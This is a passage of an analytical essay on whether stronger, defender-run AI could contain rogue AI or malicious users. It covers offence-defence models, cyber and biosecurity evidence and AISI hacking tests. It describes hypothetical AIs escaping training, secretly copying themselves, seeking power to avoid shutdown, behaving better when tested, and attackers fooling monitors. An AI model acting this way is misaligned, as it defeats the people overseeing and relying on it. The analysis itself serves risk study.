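The thief in the previous section, with 1,000 H100s, could work on about 3,100 tasks at once, while the laboratory had 1,700 times as many chips. If the trends in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* held for two years, and the thief kept obtaining newer and more efficient models, the laboratory's advantage would grow to about 10,600 times, but the thief would be able to work on about 310,000 tasks at once.

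## The argument that stronger systems would contain a rogue one

Even a lead of 10,600 to one protects people only if the leader can use its extra computing power to defend against a small attacker. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then also working at OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the leader could. His sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with everyone else's. He applies this to malice as well as accidents, writing that someone could certainly instruct an AI to do maximum harm, but that even a maximally evil superintelligence need not mean doom.

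### Barak's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power.
2. Intelligence lets attackers do more with the resources they have, but it does the same for defenders, and the gain is finite for both.
3. Defenders will have far more intelligence working for them than attackers will.
4. The defenders' AIs will therefore discover dangerous technologies first, which leaves time to prepare.

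Barak concludes that one hostile AI reaching a given level of intelligence, however high, would not by itself doom humanity. He accepts that such an AI could still cause massive harm, and that humanity would lose if the world had only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

Barak measures intelligence in units of computing power, which he admits is an oversimplification. People can use computing power to attack, to defend or for neutral purposes such as making money. He thinks today's order survives because societies spend more on policing, defence and other ways of keeping the peace than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on causing harm. If AI multiplies what both groups can do, the same order can continue as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

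Barak's example of a dangerous technology is SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that might make nuclear weapons cheaper. If the defenders' AIs found such a shortcut first, governments could prepare for it. He therefore rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some level of technology would devastate civilisation by default.

### LeCun's good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made a shorter version of the argument a year earlier, in a January 2024 interview with TIME. The interviewer asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others gave an AI that goal. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun answered. He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful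 AI were open to all. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly.

He is right that police can keep order without being the only people with weapons. But someone with a gun can kill only a limited number of people before the police arrive, and the worry about superintelligence is that one person could use it to kill millions.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun says he expects gradual progress, with no moment when somebody suddenly switches on a superintelligence. He thinks breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to get far ahead. Other researchers, he says, reproduced AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, within three months. He argues that if a hostile government built an AI to manipulate voters, it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant,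 which would be at least as smart and would treat the messages as spam.

LeCun concludes that developers should release their models openly, so that progress is as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". This fits badly with Barak's argument. If breakthroughs spread within months, neither a rogue nor the defenders can get far ahead. Both sides would run much the same models, and the defenders' remaining advantage would be having more chips.

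LeCun's confidence also depends on slow progress. He said in April 2026 that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). If AI systems speed up AI research, defenders will have much less time to respond to each new ability.

### The argument in symbols

Barak gives no formula, but one way to write his sketch in symbols is

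D × m(D) > r × A × m(A).

A is the computing power used for the attack, and D is the computing power used for defence. The multipliers m(A) and m(D) are how much useful work each side gets from a unit of computing power, which depends mainly on how good its models are. The last symbol, r, is the number of units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack. Containment holds as long as the left side is larger.

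Suppose a rogue has 1,000 H100s and the defenders use 1% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents in Stanford HAI's worldwide count. D is then 171,000, which is 171 times the rogue's compute. With equal multipliers, containment fails once r exceeds 171.

The 1% is a guess, because nobody publishes how much computing power goes to defence. The world total also keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts it at 20.2 million by 31 March 2026, which would raise the ratio to 202. Other changes matter much more, as this table shows using the world total of 17.1 million.

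| Attacker's H100 equivalents | Share of the world's chips on defence | Attacker's work per chip, compared with the defenders' | Containment fails once r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | the same | about 10,700 |
| 1,000 | 1% | the same | 171 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | the same | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1% | ten times as much | 17 |
| 100,000 | 1% | the same | 1.7 |

The argument is strongest against a terrorist group running a single copy of a stolen model on 16 chips. Stronger systems would provide hardly any protection against a state with its own frontier cluster, unless far more than 1% of the world's chips are used for defence.

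The defenders' position improves over time if the attacker's supply of chips stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Two more years at that rate would raise the ratio for the 1,000-chip rogue from 171 to about 1,500. But if the rogue's newer models could design a weapon with no practical defence, r would be too high for any ratio to help.

### What North Korea does and does not prove

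Barak's main example is North Korea. He notes that it has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He writes that the country might well have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per capita.

The example supports part of his case. North Korea has not conquered the South or used a nuclear weapon, and South Korea has become rich within range of its missiles. A hostile government with terrible weapons can evidently exist for years without taking over or devastating the world if other governments are much stronger.

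But those stronger states failed to prevent North Korea from getting the bomb. In 1994 the US government considered bombing the country's plutonium reactor but held back, partly because it expected a war that would devastate South Korea. It then tried a deal, sanctions and more talks, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

Nobody has disarmed the regime since then either. The US military has about 3,700 nuclear warheads, roughly 70 for each North Korean one, but they cannot stop a missile in flight. They deter Kim Jong Un by convincing him that he would not survive launching a nuclear attack. American strength limits what Kim can gain from his weapons much more than it limits how many people he could kill. A North Korean bomb that reached Seoul would kill just as many people if the United States had twice as many warheads.

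This kind of containment works because Kim wants to survive and his adversaries know where to find him. A cult that welcomes the end of the world doesn't want to survive, and a rogue AI with hidden copies in several countries may be impossible to find. The United States and its allies have also had decades to study one hostile state, North Korea, but they might have much less time to study several hostile groups, each with its own copy of a superintelligence.

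In the discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, Barak said that the defenders must dominate completely, the way the United States dominates North Korea in nuclear weapons, and that a balance like the one between the United States and Russia would not be enough. This clarification makes his claim more plausible but narrower, since it no longer covers a rogue state that has nearly caught up.

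Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes anyone's control. If he is right, the number of people who can cause a catastrophe may matter more than how strong each is compared with a superpower.

### An attack before the defenders can respond

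Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has led an international scientific report on AI safety, has debated these questions with LeCun many times. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to the claim that good AIs would win because good people outnumber bad ones. He thinks a rogue AI could choose a kind of attack that favours the attacker, with biological weapons as the prime candidate. The attacker can develop a disease in secret and release it all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people are already dying.

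In that case, the defenders would put most of their computing power to use too late. They could put 171,000 chips to work on a vaccine the next morning and might have a good design very soon. But they would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, and more chips would speed up only some of that work.

Bengio also explains that armies have rarely used biological weapons because a disease can spread back to the side that released it, and even an attacker with a cure could not be sure that it would work once the germ had mutated. That risk would usually deter the owners of a malicious superintelligence, who can fall ill too, but not a rogue AI trying to eliminate humanity. The objection is therefore more worrying with a rogue AI or an apocalyptic cult than with a government like North Korea's.

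Barak argues that intelligence cannot multiply an attacker's resources without limit. He adds that the resources needed for very large attacks may grow faster than the damage. He argues that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. If the resources needed rose with the 1.5th power of the number of deaths, for example, an attack that killed 1,000 times as many people would require about 32,000 times the resources.

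A reader on LessWrong doubted that the record of terrorism supports this. Terrorists may gain less politically from each additional death and so put little effort into larger attacks, regardless of the resources those would require. A contagious disease also seems to be an exception, because the attacker only has to cause the first infections and the victims then spread the disease.

Barak expects the damage from an attack to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort increases. At first more effort does little, then the damage rises steeply, and then it levels off because the last survivors are very hard to reach. The curve is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could easily kill everyone. It is much less reassuring about the steep middle part, where a little more effort does much more damage, and Barak agreed in the discussion that it would be no comfort if an attack killed only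 90% of people.

He also doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main thing limiting attackers. He cites Pearl Harbor, the 11 September 2001 attacks and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as large attacks where more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. The attackers might not have gone ahead if they had predicted the results better.

But the list includes only attacks that succeeded, so it omits plots that failed because the attackers lacked skill, such as Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. Better scientific advice could have helped the cult far more than better predictions would have restrained it.

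### Every domain at once

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, object that defenders have to succeed everywhere. Under what they call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain and winning there is enough to take over the world. They use this to dispute the usual hope that several imperfect layers of defence will add up to a good one, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Their hypothetical example is an AI that escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon once and threatens to fire it again.

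The theorem is true almost by definition, because "enough" already means sufficient for the outcome. It is harder to say which domains qualify. An AI that was unbeatable at hacking could steal fortunes and shut down power grids, but it might still not control the world. Barten and Martin think the ability to make an incredibly deadly biological weapon would plausibly be enough. Someone who only wants to cause mass harm would need even less capability, because they would not have to control anything afterwards.

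The inequality changes when there are several domains. Suppose that defenders need r₁ units of defence per unit of attack in hacking, r₂ in biology and so on. The attacker can put everything into one domain without saying which. Defenders who must commit their resources in advance have to cover all of them, so with equal multipliers containment requires

D > A × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …).

If five domains each need 40 units, the defender needs 200 in total, so an advantage of 171 to 1 would fail even though it is more than four times what any single domain needs. If the defender learned in time which attack was coming and could move everything there, an advantage of just over 40 to 1 would be enough. Early warning could therefore be extremely valuable where the defence is mostly computation, because chips can switch jobs in minutes, but a vaccine factory or a bunker is much harder to move.

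Barak's critics on LessWrong similarly argued that each new technology that could cause a catastrophe is a separate risk, and one critic argued that superintelligence could bring many of them within a few years. If defenders had a 95% chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the chances were independent, they would have only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten.

Barak thought this critic was assuming that defence against some weapons would take infinitely more resources than attack. The critic answered that a finite amount can still be far more than the defenders have. For example, defending the Earth against an asteroid is possible in principle, but people in 1825 could not have done it with a few years' warning.

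Barten and Martin consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, but still recommend many overlapping layers of defence. In a fictional example, an AI that runs a logistics network passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself to other systems. Separate monitors detect strange network traffic and unusual use of computing power, and people shut the AI down before it can do much. The defence works because the AI spreads through networks that other people are watching. A group that runs a stolen model on its own chips and stays off the internet leaves far fewer such signs.

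### Laws, trust and the skills of attackers

The premise that intelligence helps both sides alike assumes that both can use it freely. Barten and Martin point out that an attacker's AI can break into servers, hire people with stolen money and manipulate anyone it likes, while a defender's AI has to obey the law. What it may do depends on who runs it:

- A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them.
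- A police force has wider powers but has to wait until someone breaks a law, and it can act only in its own country.
- An army can act abroad, but another country may treat this as an act of war.
- A secret service can sometimes work outside local law, with the same danger if anyone finds out.
- An AI that ran the government itself could do whatever the constitution allowed, but voters might never accept it.

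Defenders also gain from acting legally. They can raise money openly, give orders to many people, ask other governments for help and expect the public to believe them. A hidden group lacks most of these advantages. Barten and Martin recognise them, and it isn't obvious which side gains more overall. Having to wait for a crime before acting is the more serious problem, because defenders may be too late if the first crime causes a pandemic.

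Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that powerful, good AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios because attack is easier than defence, people would not trust the AGIs enough to let them act, and the resources would fall short. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international cooperation or more resilient societies would solve this. The options he thinks might be enough are extreme: using force to stop anyone from building AGI, giving the job of defence to a friendly AGI that humans could not correct, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely.

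People have become more willing to trust AI since Byrnes wrote this, at least with ordinary work. For example, Anthropic lets Claude lead part of its AI research. But letting an AI run experiments is very different from letting it sabotage a foreign data centre because it suspects someone there is growing a virus. If a human has to check the evidence first, the defenders lose some of the speed that made their AI useful.

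The defenders' AI would also have to be dangerous. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a defending AI needs broadly all the abilities of the AI it defends against. Hackers and security engineers, for instance, need the same knowledge of how computers fail, and both search for weaknesses. The essay allows an exception when one general measure rules out a whole class of attacks. For example, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of searching for each one.

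Where no such measure exists, a weak AI cannot reliably protect people from a strong one. Containing a superintelligence then requires building another, which may be unsafe even if its owner has good intentions.

### If the defenders' own AI turns hostile

Bengio's other objection is that an AI may seek power or try to avoid being switched off because this would help it with almost any task, including a harmless one from its owner. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. A company that wanted only to protect people could therefore end up with an AI that works against them.

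Barak wants AIs that follow detailed rules extremely reliably, even when someone is trying to trick them, but he writes that nobody knows how to achieve this today. His argument for containment depends on aligned AIs dominating unaligned ones, and a large number of defending chips does not ensure that.

Even a small failure could matter, because chips that change sides reduce the defence and add to the attack. In the example with 171 defending chips for each hostile one, suppose that a fraction f of the defending chips turns hostile. With equal multipliers, containment now requires

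171 × (1 − f) > r × (1 + 171 × f).

The defence fails once about 8.6% of the defending chips change sides if r is 10, or about 0.4% if r is 100. Both figures pessimistically assume that every chip that changes sides joins the attack with full force. A defending AI might instead refuse to work or make mistakes, which would weaken the defence much less.

A police force with a few corrupt officers can still keep order because most officers are honest. AIs may be more alike than police officers, so if one is misaligned, many others could be too. A commenter on LessWrong argued that if developers fail to align their AIs, different systems will probably go wrong for the same reason. Many defending chips might also run copies of a single model. Using models from several companies would help, but less if the companies trained them in similar ways.

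### Finding the danger first

Barak's last premise is that defenders will have time to prepare because their better AIs will discover each danger first. An example in his own essay shows why discovery is not enough. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Barak uses the case to argue that people must start building safety measures early because adopting them takes a long time.

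Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is very short compared with those 24 years. If a leading company finds a new kind of attack, it can warn software makers and help them fix their products within that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not install the fix for years. AI could write fixes faster without making the hospital install them any sooner.

Barak is more optimistic about governments. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when they mobilised quickly and enforced harsh restrictions. That is fair evidence that governments can act in an emergency, but they imposed most of those measures after people had begun to die. His argument depends on them acting on a warning, before anything has happened.

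He also argues that detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing their requests. He quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that houses escape burglary because of their alarms, not their locks. An AI company that relies on refusals fails as soon as a user gets one dangerous answer. If the company looks for suspicious behaviour instead, the user has to avoid detection on every request.

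Even a weak monitor can catch someone who makes many dangerous requests. Suppose a monitor catches only 1% of dangerous requests, and each one has an independent chance of being caught. Someone who makes 500 of them would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. Real attackers can lower their chance of being caught by splitting a project between accounts or disguising its purpose. The company also has to investigate many innocent people. Barak gives the example of a biology question that 90% of users ask for good reasons.

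This kind of detection could catch a customer like the weapons group in Yemen, but not people who run a stolen or downloaded model themselves. Barak's burglar alarm would have to detect them by other signs, such as a large purchase of chips or an order for laboratory supplies.

### What evidence would test the premises

The size of the defenders' lead is the easiest premise to check. Analysts already count chips, but they don't know how many are used for defence. Companies and governments could publish that figure without revealing what those chips do. If about 0.01% of chips are used for defence, rather than 1%, the rogue system with 1,000 chips would face fewer than two defending chips for each of its own.

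Researchers could test whether intelligence helps both sides alike by giving the same models to an attacking team and a defending team on a simulated network. If the defenders won more often as the models improved, that would support Barak's argument, at least for hacking. AISI's tests cover only the attacking side. No one could safely run the same contest with a deadly virus, but health agencies could measure how quickly they can design, produce and distribute a treatment for a harmless one.

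Researchers could test the claim that defenders find dangers first by recording when a leading model first gained a dangerous ability, when most people at risk had protection against it, and when the first open model gained the same ability. Barak's premise holds if protection regularly comes before the open model. To test the claim that larger attacks cost disproportionately more, researchers would need data on the costs and aims of failed plots as well as successful ones. Very large attacks have been so rare that the answer would remain uncertain.

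The reliability of the defending AIs is harder to establish. Thousands of clean tests cannot prove that a model will never turn against its instructions, and a single incident is enough to disprove it. A model might also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

Whether harm depends on relative power depends partly on what people mean by harm. If they mean conquest, North Korea is good evidence that it does, because a weak state cannot rule much stronger ones. If they mean deaths, an attacker can be weaker than everyone else as long as it has a weapon that takes far more resources to stop than to use, which means a high value of r in the inequality.

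## Whether attack or defence gains more from AI

The value of r depends on the kind of attack, because stopping a computer worm takes different work from stopping a biological virus. It can also change as both sides spend more. Security researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. Disputes about whether good AI would beat bad AI are often mainly about this balance.

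"Offence-defence balance" has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes cost, damage and difficulty, among others, and these measures can favour different sides. A type of attack might be expensive and usually fail, yet kill a million people when it works. The paper calls deciding which side is ahead "probably not so useful", because the sensible aim is to help defenders either way. But the answer matters for containment, because it determines how large a lead the defenders need.

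### Why the amount of spending matters

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. One older definition implies that nothing changes, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

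Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, which leaves the attacker with an average of

A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws in the program, the results are:

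| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who finds as many | Usable flaws for an attacker who finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. This is a problem for Barak's argument, which depends on the ratio between the two sides' resources. In the last column the ratio is always ten to one, but the attacker can have 25 ways in or none. The defender needs more resources than the attacker, and also enough to find nearly every flaw.

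The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add with almost every update, and it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts, because it has already fixed much of what the attacker finds. That could well happen when both sides use similar AI models.

Missiles are a harder case for the defender. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, 2.5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 25 out of 100, so if both sides spend ten times as much, ten times as many get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could put enough interceptors in the sky to change this, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think defenders might be able to use enough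 interceptors against swarms of small drones, and they leave attacks with pathogens to later research.

### Easy nuclear weapons

For some technologies, no practical amount of defence may be enough either. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

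Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students it expelled would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries, using paid informants and police raids on private homes. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight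 civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it is false.

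A superintelligence in the wrong hands could be what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, or it could discover one. Finding each danger first, as Barak hopes defenders will, may not help. In Bostrom's story of a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the well-meaning Szilard finds the danger first but has no defence to prepare.

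Others doubt that technology is making the world more vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything similar. Other evidence fits his view. Estimates of war deaths per head show no clear long-term trend since 1400, despite machine guns and aircraft. The prices of computing and of reading DNA have each fallen about a millionfold or more, but neither fall led to a matching rise in successful attacks. This may be because most attackers also have something to defend, so whoever invents a new weapon soon has a reason to look for protection against it.

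This record has weaknesses, however. Deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, since trench warfare in the First World War favoured the defence and still killed millions of soldiers. Even a brief advantage can be enough for conquest, and the conquered gain nothing if the balance recovers a century later. A cult that wants the world to end has no need to protect itself. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so very few people have ever had the power to devastate a continent. The record is a good reason to expect AI-assisted crime to stay manageable, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a new kind of weapon that many people could use.

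### From a software flaw to an installed fix

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it and tell the maker, who then writes, tests and publishes a fix, called a *patch*. Every customer then has to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then attack machines that still run the old one.

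AI can speed up most of these stages for both sides. It can find flaws, write and test patches, and turn a newly published patch into an attack. Installing patches is harder to speed up. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of use to update it, or wait for the manufacturer to approve the patch. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be no one to approve it.

Microsoft published a patch 59 days before the WannaCry worm spread in 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England.

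Suppose, as a rough guess, that defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. An attack 60 days after the patch's release could still hit a quarter of the machines. If AI lets attackers strike after one day, they could hit 98%. If defenders also become 15 times faster, patching half of the remaining machines every two days, attackers could still hit 71% after one day. To reduce that to a quarter, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining machines every 12 hours.

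*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model in which the defender can spend on finding problems or on responding to them. When attacks are very cheap, all the extra money should go into responding faster. This cuts the expected time that the system is compromised by about 60% and the defender's total costs by about 40%, compared with a defender who can only get better at finding problems. These results are for chosen parameter values, and real organisations may differ.

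Some defenders are better protected than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that customers benefit from what companies like Apple and Google spend on security, but that many also run their own software, which they have to secure themselves. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a very large technology company might already be near the bottom of the table, where more AI on both sides helps the defender, while a small hospital is probably near the top, where it helps the attacker.

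### What the British tests found

The UK's AISI has measured how quickly AI is improving at attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend too.

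Single hacking tasks are easier for AI models than a whole break-in. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

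Those networks were weakly defended. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than a human expert would charge for a day. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for a single run. It adds that AISI had spent five months building the network and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

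The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic software protected the computers, but no person or AI monitored or responded to its alarms. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

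Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

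Attackers have improved less at staying hidden than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular, which tested Astra before AISI published its result, also found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, though the two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened". If the evasion figures are representative, people who watch a network closely still have a fair chance of catching an AI that gets in easily.

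That could change, and the loss would be greatest for defenders who rely on AI for monitoring. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) divides an attacker's gain from AI into two parts. AI makes the attack itself stronger and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second part is zero if the defender has no AI and grows as the defender adds more. An attacker who learned to fool one widely used monitor would weaken every organisation using it.

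### Giving defenders the strongest models first

AI companies have tried to use their lead for defence by initially restricting access to their best hacking models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it started an initiative worth over $100 million to protect critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Defenders are meant to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

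OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reports that the model found and used two zero-days in one internal test, and that OpenAI was informing the software's maintainers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests more often. It says Astra refuses 91.5% of them on its test of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can keep trying, the remaining 8.5% is a reason to monitor accounts as well.

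The first head start was short. In early May, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A restriction by one company gives defenders little time if a rival soon sells something similar.

Little public evidence shows how many attacks early access has prevented. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI take the comparison with GPT-5.5 as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but an absence of disaster could also mean that defenders used the time well or that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. Counting repaired flaws would not settle the question either, because a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. The two zero-days in OpenAI's test are a small, clear benefit if the patches reach users.

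### Diseases and countermeasures

Making a pathogen for an attack could take months or years, but the defenders gain from that delay only if somebody notices the project. Otherwise, their own slow work starts when a doctor or a laboratory recognises that patients have something unusual.

The COVID-19 pandemic gives an idea of how much longer it takes to test and distribute a vaccine than to design one. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, nearly 11 months after the genome was published. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

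An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days, though it might save much more by predicting which designs will pass their trials or by planning factories better. Pilz and colleagues add that a good design may be hard to find. They warn that even a very capable AI for predicting protein shapes might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker AI.

Governments and vaccine makers have adopted a target of 100 days from recognising a new threat to having a vaccine ready for first use. Suppose 100 people have the disease when the threat is recognised, and infections double every five days. By day 100, about 100 million people will have been infected. If masks, closures and cleaner air slow the doubling to every ten days, the total will be about 100,000, which is over 99% fewer infections before the first vaccine arrives.

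Clean air and good masks can also help against a disease that nobody knew about in advance. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has the advantage only if it can cover nearly every opening. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against every disease that someone might create, but clean air and masks offer some protection against many airborne ones. It is uncertain whether that comes close enough to full coverage, because people need to use the protection consistently and they get tired of masks.

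The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such a large claim, though the time it takes to produce vaccines also supports it.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

The advantage of biological attack matters less if hardly anyone can carry one out. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks like those involved in working with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

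These models clearly did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who would need a different kind of help, or about the stronger models of late 2026.

Written tests make AI look more dangerous. In December 2025, AISI reported that some models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were giving laypeople access to more advanced laboratory expertise, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to diagnose a failed experiment while the person running it cannot describe the problem accurately or has unsteady hands.

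AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous biological ability. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices serious help towards a biological weapon. These decisions show that the companies' tests no longer gave enough reassurance, but not how much more likely a novice would be to succeed. The trial was designed to measure that increase, which is what a defender would most like to know.

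### Whether a lead of months is long enough

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it has spread to nearly everyone. She argued in a 2025 essay that trying to stop the spread permanently is the wrong approach to misuse, because each ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She would rather use the buffer to make society harder to hurt.

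Bernardi and colleagues (2024) divide that work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Companies that make DNA to order can help avoid an attack by checking who their customers are. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Clean air in public buildings helps defend against an attack, and spare hospital beds help remedy the damage. For a cyberattack, the equivalents might be closing suspicious accounts, installing patches and keeping backups offline.

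Haigh expects open models with hacking skills like Astra's to appear during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. The next table compares a six-month buffer with how long different protections take. The times are rough guesses, except for the vaccine figures.

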